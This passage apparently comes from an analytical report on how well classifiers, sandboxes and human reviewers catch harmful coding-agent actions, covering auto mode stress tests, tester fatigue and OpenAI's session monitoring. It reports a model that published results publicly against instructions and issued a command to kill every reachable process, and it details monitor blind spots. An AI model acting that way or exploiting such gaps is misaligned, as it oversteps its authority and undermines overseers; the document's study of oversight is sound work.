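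The miss rate was still 70% on the actions the classifier did review. Ji and colleagues had placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and given them nearly identical names. Telling them apart often required knowing who owned a job, and the classifier doesn't see the results of the agent's searches. Anthropic's 52 failures came from ordinary work and were noticeable enough that somebody objected, so they were probably easier to recognise. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different tasks and don't dispute Anthropic's figure.

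Auto mode is meant to handle unclear requests, though. Anthropic gives "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" as examples of requests where it should stop an agent from guessing. In the stress test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised changes to branches and 17 of 32 to computing jobs.

The classifier was stricter when the target was a live system other people used. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. Lowering the threshold for flagging an action would have a similar effect, so the classifier may have become more cautious without getting better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

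Another Claude model labeled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic announced the changes that followed Apollo's attacks.

### Effects that the command text hides

The effects of some commands depend on files that the classifier hasn't seen. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard clean-up command that deletes whatever is listed in a file in the project.

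Their test contained 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task had a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That share fell to 6.9% when the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a language model what changed. Both setups used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so the auto mode result doesn't measure Anthropic's own model.

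A further comparison, outside Claude Code, separates the effect of this evidence from the effect of stricter judgment:

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Request, earlier steps and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting an action's effects reduced harm at least as much as observing them did, but with predictions the reviewer still blocked most of the safe twins. It could distinguish them from their harmful counterparts only when it observed the effects. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where less of the harm was hidden in tools, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced harm by a smaller amount, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

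Caper can undo only what happens inside the copy, so Wu and colleagues disabled its network access. A developer would need another way to check commands that act on remote systems, such as one that deletes a branch from a shared server.

### How human reviewers compare

Auto mode replaces a person clicking "approve", so it could be an improvement even with a high miss rate. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the request did no harm.

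The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The full breakdown follows from the published totals:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer of this kind to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

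The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier whose main weakness is judging consent. Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, so the study doesn't show how many harmless commands each would have blocked.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely cause, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been those who approved most quickly.

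Claude Code's users behave similarly. By August 2026 they were approving 97% of permission requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. They may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them and have more reason to disagree.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

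### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for something rare, such as a weapon in a suitcase. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. The same problem could affect breast screening, where only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

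*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change consistently. Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because a suspicious shape is less likely to be a weapon when weapons are rare. It becomes a mistake when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

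The effect was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average. In most of the studies, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and few studies went below 1%, so they are only a rough guide to failures that occur once in 10,000 actions. A user who approves a command without reading it also has a different problem from a screener who examines a bag but sets too high a threshold for flagging it.

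Feedback can make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

Practice with frequent targets can help people find rare ones. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* later found no reliable benefit from showing people which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at.

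In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated the successful method with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. Adding 50 practice images with feedback improved detection in the ordinary images without increasing false alarms, whether the practice images came in one burst or were scattered throughout.

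The benefit didn't extend to other targets. When students had to look for both T and O but the practice images contained only one of these letters, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that practice drew people's eyes towards shapes like the practised target but didn't make them examine more of the image, which may explain this result. Becker and colleagues concluded that practice works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

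Airports already do something similar, using software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. But the method may not help in every job. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having each image screened twice.

A company whose employees approve an agent's actions could add fake dangerous commands to the requests they review. To improve detection, the fakes would have to resemble the accidents the agent causes, because practice on mass deletions might not help reviewers notice a file named "~". The company could also use the fakes to measure how many such commands its reviewers miss, as Anthropic did with one fake per tester.

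### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor its employees' coding agents, mostly after the agents have acted. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the system had checked tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 sessions triggered an alert of moderate severity, and that many of these came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real session triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

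Fewer than one session in 10,000 therefore led to such an alert, few enough for people to review. The monitor's miss rate is much harder to establish. OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported. Even if employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, it could still miss up to 10% of failures of that kind. The result would also put no limit on the miss rate for failures that nobody noticed, since employees could not have reported those.

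A few months later, a new model exposed gaps in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only in an internal chat, but it followed a conflicting instruction in the task and published them on a public website. In other cases, each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence did not. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the entire session and can stop it to alert the user.

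OpenAI then reran a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model could reach on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so classifying it by its outcome would understate the danger. The incidents had also guided the safeguards' design, whereas Apollo tested Anthropic's classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

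The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, objected that OpenAI had not explained why its earlier monitoring caught the problem only after it had happened. He also pointed out that the model had often revealed what it was doing, and that similar incidents could remain unknown if a model did not reveal them. Random checks of unflagged sessions could reveal such incidents, but if they are very rare, OpenAI would need to check a great many sessions.
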